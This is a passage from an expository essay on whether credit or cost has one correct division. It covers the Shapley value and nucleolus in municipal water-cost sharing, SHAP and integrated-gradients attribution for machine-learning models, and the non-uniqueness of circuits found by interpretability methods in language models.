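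The nucleolus meets three of Shapley's four conditions (it is complete and symmetric, and it gives dummies nothing) but fails additivity. Yet like the Shapley value, it is the only rule that meets a plausible list of conditions, as Arkady Sobolev proved in 1975. His conditions are completeness and symmetry, which Young assumes throughout, plus *covariance* and *consistency*. Covariance means that changing the currency only converts the charges, and that including a cost that belongs to one player alone only adds that cost to that player's charge.

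Consistency means that no subgroup would want to reopen the agreement. If C's charge is fixed at 0.967, its amount under the nucleolus, A and B must pay the remaining 9.633. Separate waterworks would cost them 6.5 and 4.2, so they save 1.067 between them. Splitting that saving equally gives charges of 5.967 and 3.667, the same as under the nucleolus. Under the Shapley value, C pays 1.033, and an equal split of A and B's saving would lower A's charge from 6.033 to 5.933, so A has a reason to renegotiate.

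Young thinks Sobolev's theorem is most persuasive for problems with a non-empty core, and the three-town problem has one. So B should pay 3.533 according to one uniqueness theorem and 3.667 according to another. Both proofs are correct, and no further measurement by the towns' engineers would favour either figure.

### Eighteen municipalities in Sweden

Young and colleagues also tested the methods on eighteen municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden, that were planning their water supply from 1970 to 1980. Calculating the cost for each of the 262,143 possible groups was impractical, so the researchers combined the municipalities into six units. Supplying the units separately would have cost 108.61 million kronor, compared with 83.82 million for a joint system.

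H, which includes the city of Helsingborg, already had a pipeline system from a lake, with spare capacity. On its own, it would have paid 17.08 million. Its share of the joint system ranged from 10.71 to 21.00 million, depending on the method. Water agencies commonly use one of these methods, *separable costs–remaining benefits*. It charges each member the cost that member adds to the full project, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to each member's willingness to pay minus that charge.

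| Method | H's bill (million kronor) | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| By population | 21.00 | H and M pay more than they would alone |
| By demand | 16.01 | M pays more than it would alone |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 13.28 | H, K and L pay more than they would as a trio; K pays less if the project costs more |
| Weak nucleolus | 12.52 | Can give money to a member that saves the others nothing |
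| Proportional nucleolus | 12.46 | Complicated, as are the other game-theoretic methods |
| Nucleolus | 12.06 | K pays less if the project costs more |
| Shapley value | 10.71 | H, K and L pay more than they would as a trio |

H, K and L could supply themselves for 27.26 million kronor. They would pay 430,000 kronor more than that under the Shapley value, and about 2.5 million more under the water agencies' method. The Shapley value is therefore outside the core here, although it was in the core for the three towns. Young shows that it is guaranteed to be in the core if each player adds less to the cost the larger the group it joins. The three towns meet this condition, but the Swedish units do not.

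Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best, though they favour the proportional nucleolus. The municipalities had chosen to share costs by population, even though this method charges two of the six units more than they would pay alone. The principles of fair division were thus a good guide to who had grounds for complaint but a rather poor guide to which method the parties would accept. Nobody could dispute the population figures, whereas the other methods depended on forecasts of demand and estimates of what hypothetical pipelines would cost. Rising costs and slower growth in demand later led people to question the arrangement.

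### What should happen when costs change?

Suppose the Swedish project had run 4 million kronor over budget, while every smaller group's alternative cost the same as before. Under the nucleolus, K's bill would fall from 5.00 to 4.51 million. It is hard to see why K should profit from an overrun. A method is *monotonic in the aggregate* if a rise in the total cost alone never lowers anyone's charge. The Shapley value and the weak nucleolus both meet this condition and divide the overrun equally, adding about 0.67 million to each unit's bill. Young and colleagues doubt that an equal division is fair to units with very different stakes in the project. The proportional nucleolus divides the overrun in proportion to what each unit saves by taking part.

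Young's 1985 result concerns a stronger requirement, *monotonicity*, under which no member of a group pays less when that group's cost rises and all other groups' costs stay the same. Young proved that with five or more players, no monotonic method always chooses from the core when the core is non-empty. The core is still compatible with the weaker test for overruns, because the weak nucleolus stays in the core and passes that test.

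The proof is a single example, which is easier to follow with earnings to be shared instead of costs. Five partners can earn 11 together. Partners 3 and 5 could earn 3 by themselves, and so could partners 1, 2 and 3. Partners 1, 3 and 4 could earn 9, as could partners 2, 4 and 5, and partners 1, 2, 4 and 5. Only one division is in the core, meaning that it gives every group at least what it could earn by itself, and it pays the partners 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1 in order. If the earnings of partners 1, 2, 4 and 5 as a group rise to 12, and the earnings of all five together also rise to 12, there is again only one division in the core, but it pays 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Partners 2 and 4 each lose 1, although they belong to both of the groups whose earnings rose.

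Requiring monotonicity therefore means giving up the core, at least in some cases. A stronger condition, *strong monotonicity*, requires that a player that adds at least as much to every group in one problem as in another never gets a smaller share in the first. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) shows that the Shapley value is the only complete and symmetric method that meets this condition. The proof does not use additivity or the dummy condition, so people who find those two artificial can derive the Shapley value without them.

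Strong monotonicity matters when people can influence the costs that a firm divides. If a division manager cuts the costs of every group that includes the division, a method without this property may still raise the division's charge. Young therefore recommends the Shapley value for costs that a firm allocates repeatedly, and the nucleolus for one-off investments where participants might withdraw. His recommendation depends on the purpose of the allocation and does not reject either theorem.

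### When the players come in quantities

Unlike a town, which either joins the waterworks or stays out, a factory can make any amount of each product. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of which matters individually. Economists later used this extension for pricing by treating each tiny unit of output as a player.

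Let *F*(*q*) be the cost of producing the quantities *q*, and let *q*\* be the planned output. The *Aumann–Shapley price* of product *i* is

*p*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*q*ᵢ)(*tq*\*) d*t*.

The price of product *i* is the average cost of one more unit of it as production grows from nothing to the planned amounts, with all products growing in proportion. If producing nothing costs nothing, charging these prices recovers the total cost exactly.

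Suppose two products have the joint cost *F* = *q*₁²*q*₂, and a firm plans to make one unit of each, for a total cost of 1. At a fraction *t* of the plan, the marginal cost is 2*t*² for the first product and *t*² for the second. The continuous method charges each product its average marginal cost over the plan, which is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. If we instead treat each product as either present or absent, neither costs anything without the other, so the Shapley value charges each 1/2. The continuous method differs because it also counts the costs at intermediate levels of output. Whether those levels are relevant depends on what the firm wants to know.

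Aumann–Shapley pricing has uniqueness theorems too. One, from the early 1980s, relies on additivity and some further conditions. *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) replaces additivity with an incentive requirement that a product's price should not rise if its marginal cost falls at every level of output. Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only symmetric method that satisfies this requirement.

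Its main rival among economists is *Ramsey pricing*, which starts from a different goal. It sets prices so that the benefit to consumers, minus the cost of production, is as large as possible while the firm breaks even. If demand for each product depends only on its own price, the result is

(*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ = *k*/|ηᵢ|,

where *c*ᵢ is the marginal cost, ηᵢ measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and *k* is the same for every product. Buyers who respond half as much face twice the percentage mark-up. The economist W. Arthur Lewis illustrated the consequence with a toll bridge: a man crossing to see his dying father pays heavily, while a man who only wants the view gets off lightly. Young questions whether this is fair, and asks whether poor families who need a telephone for emergencies should subsidise businesses' long-distance calls. Two products with identical costs have the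 same Aumann–Shapley price, but their Ramsey prices can differ because their buyers do.

### Is symmetry a reason or a whim?

The allocation depends heavily on symmetry. Defenders can give a reason for the equal split, which critics might suspect of merely avoiding a decision. The 0.8 million saving requires all three towns, so the whole amount disappears if any one of them leaves. Nothing in the costs makes one town's part in it larger than another's, so anyone who proposes to split it 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would have to justify the difference. Young adds that without symmetry, a method could charge everything to whichever player happened to be listed first.

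Another argument comes from probability. Il Idrissi and colleagues observe that weighting all joining orders equally gives the distribution with the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least about who comes first. *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) treats a player's value as what the player expects to contribute, given its beliefs about which group it will join. If players think every possible group of the others is equally likely, the result is the Banzhaf value. In the three-town problem, it assigns savings of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1.4, not 1.6, so the towns' expectations cannot all be fulfilled.

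For voting games, in which each group either wins or loses, Weber reports that the Shapley value is the only rule of this symmetric kind whose expectations always add up to the right total. The Banzhaf value can be rescaled to force that total, but in one of Weber's examples, the rescaled value gives large voters more influence when one of them gives up a little voting weight.

These are good reasons, but they apply only if the value function contains everything relevant. Dehez recounts that Shapley allowed for unequal weights in 1953 to reflect differences that the game leaves out. For example, if two towns have identical costs but one has ten times as many residents, an equal split between the towns treats their residents very unequally. In machine learning, Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a proposal to give more weight to joining orders that match what is known about cause and effect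 among the inputs. The case for symmetry requires anyone who wants an unequal split to justify it with a relevant difference, but people may disagree about which differences are relevant.

### What a uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley's theorem shows that anyone who accepts a value function and the four axioms must accept one particular division. But someone who rejects additivity has made no mathematical mistake, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the towns actually caused 6.033, 3.533 and 1.033 of the cost. Tijs and Driessen compare choosing a cost allocation method to choosing a voting rule, because each method has attractive properties but none has all of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that completeness is the only essential axiom for explaining models.

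People who agree on every axiom can still get different results if they describe the problem differently. In the Swedish study, some pumping equipment might have counted as either a shared or a local cost. Dividing the bill among six units and then within each unit may also give different charges from treating all eighteen municipalities separately.

In Young's example of the difficulty, a mathematician flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago, for a total fare of $540. Separate trips would cost $120, $180 and $420 respectively. A trip to New York and Boston would cost $180, one to New York and Chicago $480, and one to Boston and Chicago $510. If the three sponsors are the players, the Shapley value assigns $60 to New York, $105 to Boston and $375 to Chicago.

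Now suppose the mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago. Young points out that the lectures could just as well be the players. With the same fares and axioms, the Shapley value now charges New York a total of $52, Boston $123 and Chicago $365. Both calculations treat their players symmetrically. Someone has to decide whether to divide the cost fairly among sponsors or among lectures before applying the axioms, and none of the four axioms helps make that decision.

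## Does a prediction have one correct breakdown over its input features?

Engineers could tell the three towns what each possible waterworks would cost, but a bank has no such figures for its loan model, because the model cannot run with some of the fields left blank. Before anyone can use the axioms of fair division to divide the prediction among the fields, they have to decide what the model would have produced without some of those fields.

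### How SHAP sets up the division

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method for explaining single predictions. The players are the input features, and the total to be divided among them is the model's output for this input minus its average output. If a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% and the average is 10%, SHAP divides the 20-percentage-point difference among the fields of the application form. For every subset of fields, the value function gives the model's expected output when only those fields are known. Each field's score is its Shapley value.

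Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. If it used every subset, the regression's coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, a later algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes exact values quickly by using the trees' structure.

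These shortcuts make the calculation cheaper, but someone still has to say what "unknown" means. Three definitions are common:

- The *baseline* value replaces each unknown feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero.
- The *marginal* (or interventional) value replaces the unknown features with values from randomly drawn cases, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs.
- The *conditional* value averages the outputs only over cases that match the known features.

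The marginal and conditional values coincide when the features are independent, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes, but the features on a loan form rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value, but *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, points out that the estimation method Lundberg and Lee proposed computes the marginal value instead. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name "SHAP value" which definition produced the number.

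### One prediction, three breakdowns

The earlier function f(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 0). Both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is therefore 0.8 on average. The average of the product *x*₁*x*₂ is also 0.8.

Under the conditional definition, the expected output is 0.8 when neither input is known. Learning only that *x*₁ = 1 raises it to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, because *x*₂ is then probably positive too. Learning only that *x*₂ = 0 lowers it to 0. With both inputs known, the output is 1. So *x*₁ adds 1.8 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.4. *x*₂ adds −0.8 if it comes first and −1.6 if it comes second, for an average of −1.2. The general formulas of Il Idrissi and colleagues give the same two scores.

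| Value function | Neither known | Only *x*₁ known | Only *x*₂ known | Both known | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

All three rows describe the same prediction by the same model, and the scores in each row are Shapley values that add up to the total being divided. That total is 1 with a zero baseline and 0.2 otherwise. Yet the score for *x*₂ is zero in one row, modestly negative in another and strongly negative in the third.

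The scores differ because they measure different effects. The zero baseline is right for measuring the effect of moving the inputs from zero to their actual values, and *x*₂ gets nothing because it did not move. The marginal scores measure how setting inputs to their actual values changes the average output while the other inputs vary as they do in the data. Setting *x*₂ to 0 first removes the product term, which averages 0.8, while setting it second changes nothing.

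The conditional scores measure how far someone who knows the data, but not this case, should revise a forecast of the output on learning each input. A forecaster who has seen that *x*₁ is 1 and expects *x*₂ to be about 0.8 should lower the forecast on learning that *x*₂ is 0.

The dummy condition, under which a player that adds nothing gets nothing, still allows credit for an input that the model ignores, because it applies to the value function and not to the model's formula. For example, the model f = *x*₁ does not use *x*₂. At the point (1, 1) with the same correlation, learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so the conditional scores are 0.6 for *x*₁ and 0.4 for *x*₂. The input *x*₂ adds something in the conditional value function because it is evidence about *x*₁. With the marginal value or a zero baseline, *x*₂ adds nothing and gets nothing.

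### The argument over missing inputs

Critics raised these problems in 2020. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi compared the many versions of the Shapley value used to explain models. They gave an example in which SHAP and another method, integrated gradients, disagree and, as Bilodeau and colleagues recount, pointed out that it was unclear which was correct. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues published simple cases in which SHAP scores clash with human intuition about what matters. They could calculate the scores exactly, so estimation error did not cause the clash. Other researchers showed that conditional scores can give a lot of credit to an input that the model ignores.

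That last result is a serious objection for an engineer debugging a model, but it matters less to someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction. The marginal definition has a different problem, because it can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of work experience. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) prefers the conditional definition for this reason, arguing that a system's response to an undefined situation cannot be interpreted. It also argues that most trained models use every available feature to some degree, so ignored inputs are rare outside contrived examples. It concedes, however, that the choice may depend on the user.

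Marginal scores are also easy to manipulate because they depend on impossible inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider two features that are always equal in the data. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on impossible inputs where the two features differ. A developer could change the model's outputs there to get the desired scores without changing any prediction that users see.

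Il Idrissi and colleagues treat the value function as the most important decision in feature attribution. They recommend first choosing a quantity to explain, then a value function that equals this quantity when all the features are present, and only then a rule for splitting the quantity among the features. They also discuss recent work on choosing the value function. Their formulas for the conditional scores include the correlation between the inputs, although the model's formula does not. A newer kind of value function, which replaces ordinary conditional averages with a different projection that accounts for the dependence between inputs, gives *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂/2 to the first input and *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂/2 to the second. At (1, 0) the scores are 1 and 0 whatever the correlation, as with the zero baseline.

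They call this breakdown arguably more faithful to the model's structure. That is a good reason to use it to describe the formula, but the forecaster would still want the conditional scores. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth to compare such methods against, which is close to what Thomas meant by "incorrigible".

Changing the splitting rule can also sometimes help. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ and ignores a third input, which is correlated with *x*₁. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value assigns 16% of the output variance to the ignored input. A rule called proportional marginal effects assigns it none and splits the variance equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

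### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which does not need a value for every subset of the inputs. It starts from a baseline input *x*′, moves all the features to their actual values together in a straight line, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂*x*ᵢ)(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

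This is Aumann–Shapley pricing with features in place of products. The integral is the price per unit, and the distance from the baseline is the quantity. For the function in the table, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 1.5, the same as the Shapley value. For *x*₁²*x*₂, the two methods give different results, as they did when the function was the cost of two products.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), *x*₁ gets 0 and *x*₂ gets 1, because only *x*₂ differs from the baseline. In an image, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero for the same reason, even if the model recognises the object by its dark outline.

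*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argued that an axiomatic approach can rule out artefacts of the attribution method itself. Later researchers criticised its proof that integrated gradients is the only method with the right properties, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offered new proofs. Sarpong and Commey note that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of the proofs establishes which baseline to use, so the axioms cannot rule out artefacts caused by a poor baseline.

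In practice, attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What can a user infer from the scores?

An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. If income has a positive score, the applicant might infer that it would. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this kind of inference in a theorem published in *PNAS* in 2024.

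For example, one model might compute f(*x*) = *x*, and another g(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = ½ and 2 − *x* after that. Both output 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires *x* to get a score of 1 at *x* = 1 in both models, even though raising *x* slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions:

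1. The attribution method is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range that the user is asking about.
3. The user cannot rule out models that behave in either of the ways in question near the actual value and continue as simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

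SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the first condition. Suppose a user relies only on the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* the probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, so it already reaches this limit.

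The proof generalises the trick with f and g. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the actual input fixed and change its outputs further away, so that completeness forces the score to any value they choose. They can therefore construct models with any two local behaviours and the same score, so no test based on the scores can tell the models apart.

The theorem is about inferring how a model's output responds to changes in a feature. It does not show that every attribution is meaningless, and it does not apply to every method. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also exempt linear models, in which the output changes at a constant rate with each feature, because the scores then recover the model's behaviour exactly. Some later papers misdescribe the result. For example, Caraker,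 Arnold and Rhoads write in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, since a worst-case theorem might matter little if the scores were more reliable for ordinary models. For a simple family of one-input models, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that for some baselines the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

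They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including wine origins and credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained 10 neural networks with different random seeds and explained predictions for 20 test examples. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% across the datasets. They measured each feature's actual effect by varying it alone by up to 10% of its range and recording the change in the output. They then checked whether the scores could predict the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

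SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to more than just unusual models, at least on these two tasks.

Fortunately, someone who can run the model can answer such questions directly. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random queries never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with a probability of

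1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

In the researchers' example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. The number is large because it grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a single feature, the formula gives a detection rate of 92% with five queries. The limit *L* is a real assumption, but the researchers note that the same assumption would not fix SHAP or integrated gradients.

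### When the scores are informative

Günther and colleagues studied the same problem from the user's side. They call an explanation *informative* if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone does not. Marginal SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, because a deep enough tree can have the same scores and still make almost any predictions elsewhere. If the user also knows a limit on the tree's depth, the same scores become informative.

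In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues suggest supplying some of that knowledge along with the scores. They imagine a doctor using a model to predict heart disease. Age has a SHAP score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older. In one of their examples, the age scores of similar patients rise with age, but raising only the patient's age lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because changing the age also changes the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

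Their proposed card shows the scores of the 50 most similar patients. It also shows the range of changes in the prediction when only each patient's age is varied. If that range is narrow, the doctor can read the scores roughly as effects of age. If it is wide, the card includes a warning against reading them that way. The warning comes from running the model on altered inputs, the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

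### Correlated features and retrained models

A ranking of features can also change with the choice of model. Suppose a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed. Income might be the most important feature in the first model and the ratio of debt to income in the second, even though both models are equally accurate.

Caraker and colleagues proved a result about such cases in May 2026. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores over many cases, and not the breakdown of one prediction. They ask for three properties:

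- *Faithful*: if one feature scores higher than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the requirement that shares add up to the total.)

The four-line proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one model's scores, so it is not faithful.

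The argument depends mainly on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, and correlation alone does not guarantee instability. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the ranking of two features with equal effects reversed about half the time between retrained models, but a difference of 0.2 between their effects was enough to stop the reversals. At a correlation of 0.9, it is unclear how large the difference must be, because a difference of 0.2 gives reversals 48% of the time in one of the paper's tables and none in another. Unstable rankings do seem to be common in practice, as the researchers found them in 68% of 77 public datasets.

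The paper's proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The main theorem needs only the assumption about opposite rankings, while the paper's numerical predictions rely on further axioms about how particular kinds of models are trained. Translating the argument into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in the original axioms. The check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but a lender would still have to find out whether the assumption holds for its own features. Switching to conditional SHAP does not help when the correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles.

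A method called DASH makes the SHAP ranking of correlated features more stable by training many models and averaging their scores. In tests on artificial data, the ranking reversed 16% to 19% of the time with single models, and 3% to 4% of the time with averages over 25 models. Harder cases need more models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the ranking still reversed about 30% of the time with 25 models and became stable only with 50.

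If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value and DASH reports a tie. In a finite sample the averages are rarely exactly equal, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. The average also describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which may differ from what the lender's own model relied on. Caraker and colleagues recognise this and suggest that people debugging a deployed model report that model's own scores with a warning about instability. Averaging over models removes only the dependence on the random seed, since scoring each model still requires a value function and a splitting rule.

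### Can a stated question settle the matter?

Defenders of feature attribution can reply that the choice of value function is not arbitrary once the user says what the scores are for. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view, which they trace to Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that separated the question about influence from the technique for estimating the answer. They also propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that studies should report. On this view, the three rows in the table do not contradict each other, because each measures something different.

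This is a good reply to the charge that at least two of the table's rows must be wrong. But it requires a more precise question than most people ask. "Why was the output 1?" is too vague to determine which row applies. Even "why did this case differ from the average?" is ambiguous, because "the average" could mean the average input or the average output. In the example, the average input is (0, 0), where the output is 0, while the average output over all cases is 0.8. The first reading leads to scores of 1 and 0, and the second, with the marginal value function, leads to 0.6 and −0.4.

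Even a precise question may not determine how to split the credit. With a zero baseline, *x*₁ adds 1 at the point (1, 0) whether it comes first or second, and *x*₂ adds nothing, so there is no joint effect to divide. At (1, 1), the inputs produce one unit only together, and the same question doesn't determine how to divide it. The forecaster's question leaves the split open even at (1, 0), where *x*₁'s share could be anywhere from 1 to 1.8, depending on which input the forecaster learns first. If the forecaster learned the inputs in a known order, that order would determine the shares. Otherwise, a user could ask for the average over both orders, but that would build the Shapley value into the question.

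Many precise questions can be answered without dividing credit among the inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether earning $5,000 more would change the decision, the bank can run the model with the higher income. To find the combined effect of a higher income and a smaller debt, it can run the model again with both changes. It needs a splitting rule only if it wants to say how much of the combined effect came from each change.

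## Does a behaviour have one responsible circuit?

A bank can rerun its loan model to see what a higher income would do, but the result doesn't show which parts of the model produced the decision. To find those parts, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. This step comes before dividing credit among components, because it determines which components can receive credit. But researchers often find several circuits for the same behaviour, each of which passes the usual tests.

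### How researchers find a circuit

One of the most studied behaviours is *indirect object identification*, which means completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to" with the right name, here "Anna". The models that do this consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process the signal at each word separately. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its own output to it, so it can influence any later component. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) count 32,491 possible connections between components in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

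*Ablation* means disabling or replacing a component to see what changes. A researcher can set the component's output to zero, to its average, or to the value it has on a different input. The last option is called *activation patching*. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the researcher restored a component's normal signal in a scrambled run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a signal from a corrupted sentence, one without the relevant clue, into the normal run. This tests whether the component is necessary (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

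Software can automate the search. The program ACDC starts from the output and works backwards through the connections, deleting each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. Testing every connection this way is slow, so other methods estimate the effects. One of them, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to the components' signals, with the corrupted input as the baseline, and scores all the connections at once.

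The researcher then tests the finished circuit by ablating everything else in the model. Common scores measure how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's, how often the circuit alone gives the right answer, how often the model still gives the right answer without the circuit, and what fraction of the model's connections the circuit uses.

### What the analyst has to choose

Before getting any of these scores, an analyst has to decide:

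- which inputs represent the behaviour, and how to corrupt them
- whether the components are whole blocks, attention heads, single neurons or connections
- what replaces a removed signal
- how to measure a change in the output
- which search method to use, and when it should stop
- which connections to leave running when testing the finished circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method strongly affected a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that the scores reflected the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

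The replacement signal works like a baseline in feature attribution, and it can determine whether a component seems to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model's preference depended on the signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular city.

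The search method matters just as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with a similar method on six tasks. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared an average of 23% of the components found in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so which components a circuit included depended more on the method than on the task.

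Even arbitrary details of the search can change which circuit it finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that ACDC produced substantially different circuits when it visited the attention heads within each layer in a different order, although the heads' numbering is arbitrary. A gradient-based method also produced different circuits when they replaced the names in the sentences with other names.

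The last choice on the list affects how good a circuit looks. Some researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of one set of shared connections by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search selected.

### Two pathways that each suffice

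Even careful choices would not always lead to a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

If an analyst removes A by setting it to 0, the behaviour doesn't change, because B still carries the signal. Removing only B doesn't change it either. If the analyst instead tests which sets of components produce the behaviour on their own, A, B and the two together all pass, and only the empty circuit fails. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are each enough for the outcome. The two training documents that state the same invented fact are another example.

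Selecting the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because A and B are the same size. No other criterion that treats them alike distinguishes them either, since swapping them leaves the model unchanged. Selecting the smallest circuit also excludes the pair, the only candidate that includes both working pathways.

The analyst can determine which candidate circuit is responsible for the behaviour by setting single components by hand. Each candidate implies how the output should respond to each change. If A alone were the circuit, for example, changing B would have no effect. The table compares these implied results with the model's actual output.

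| Test | Actual output | Circuit is A | Circuit is B | Circuit is A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
| X is 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column matches the model in every row. All three candidates pass the standard test of how well a circuit works alone, shown in the first row.

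If some candidate matches the model perfectly on every test, adding tests of this kind can rule out other candidates but can't make the ambiguity worse. But the analyst in this example knew which interventions to try. In a large network, a spare pathway may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that expose such pathways as an open problem.

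### Counting every explanation in a small network

An explanation is *non-identifiable* when other, incompatible explanations also fit all the evidence considered. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

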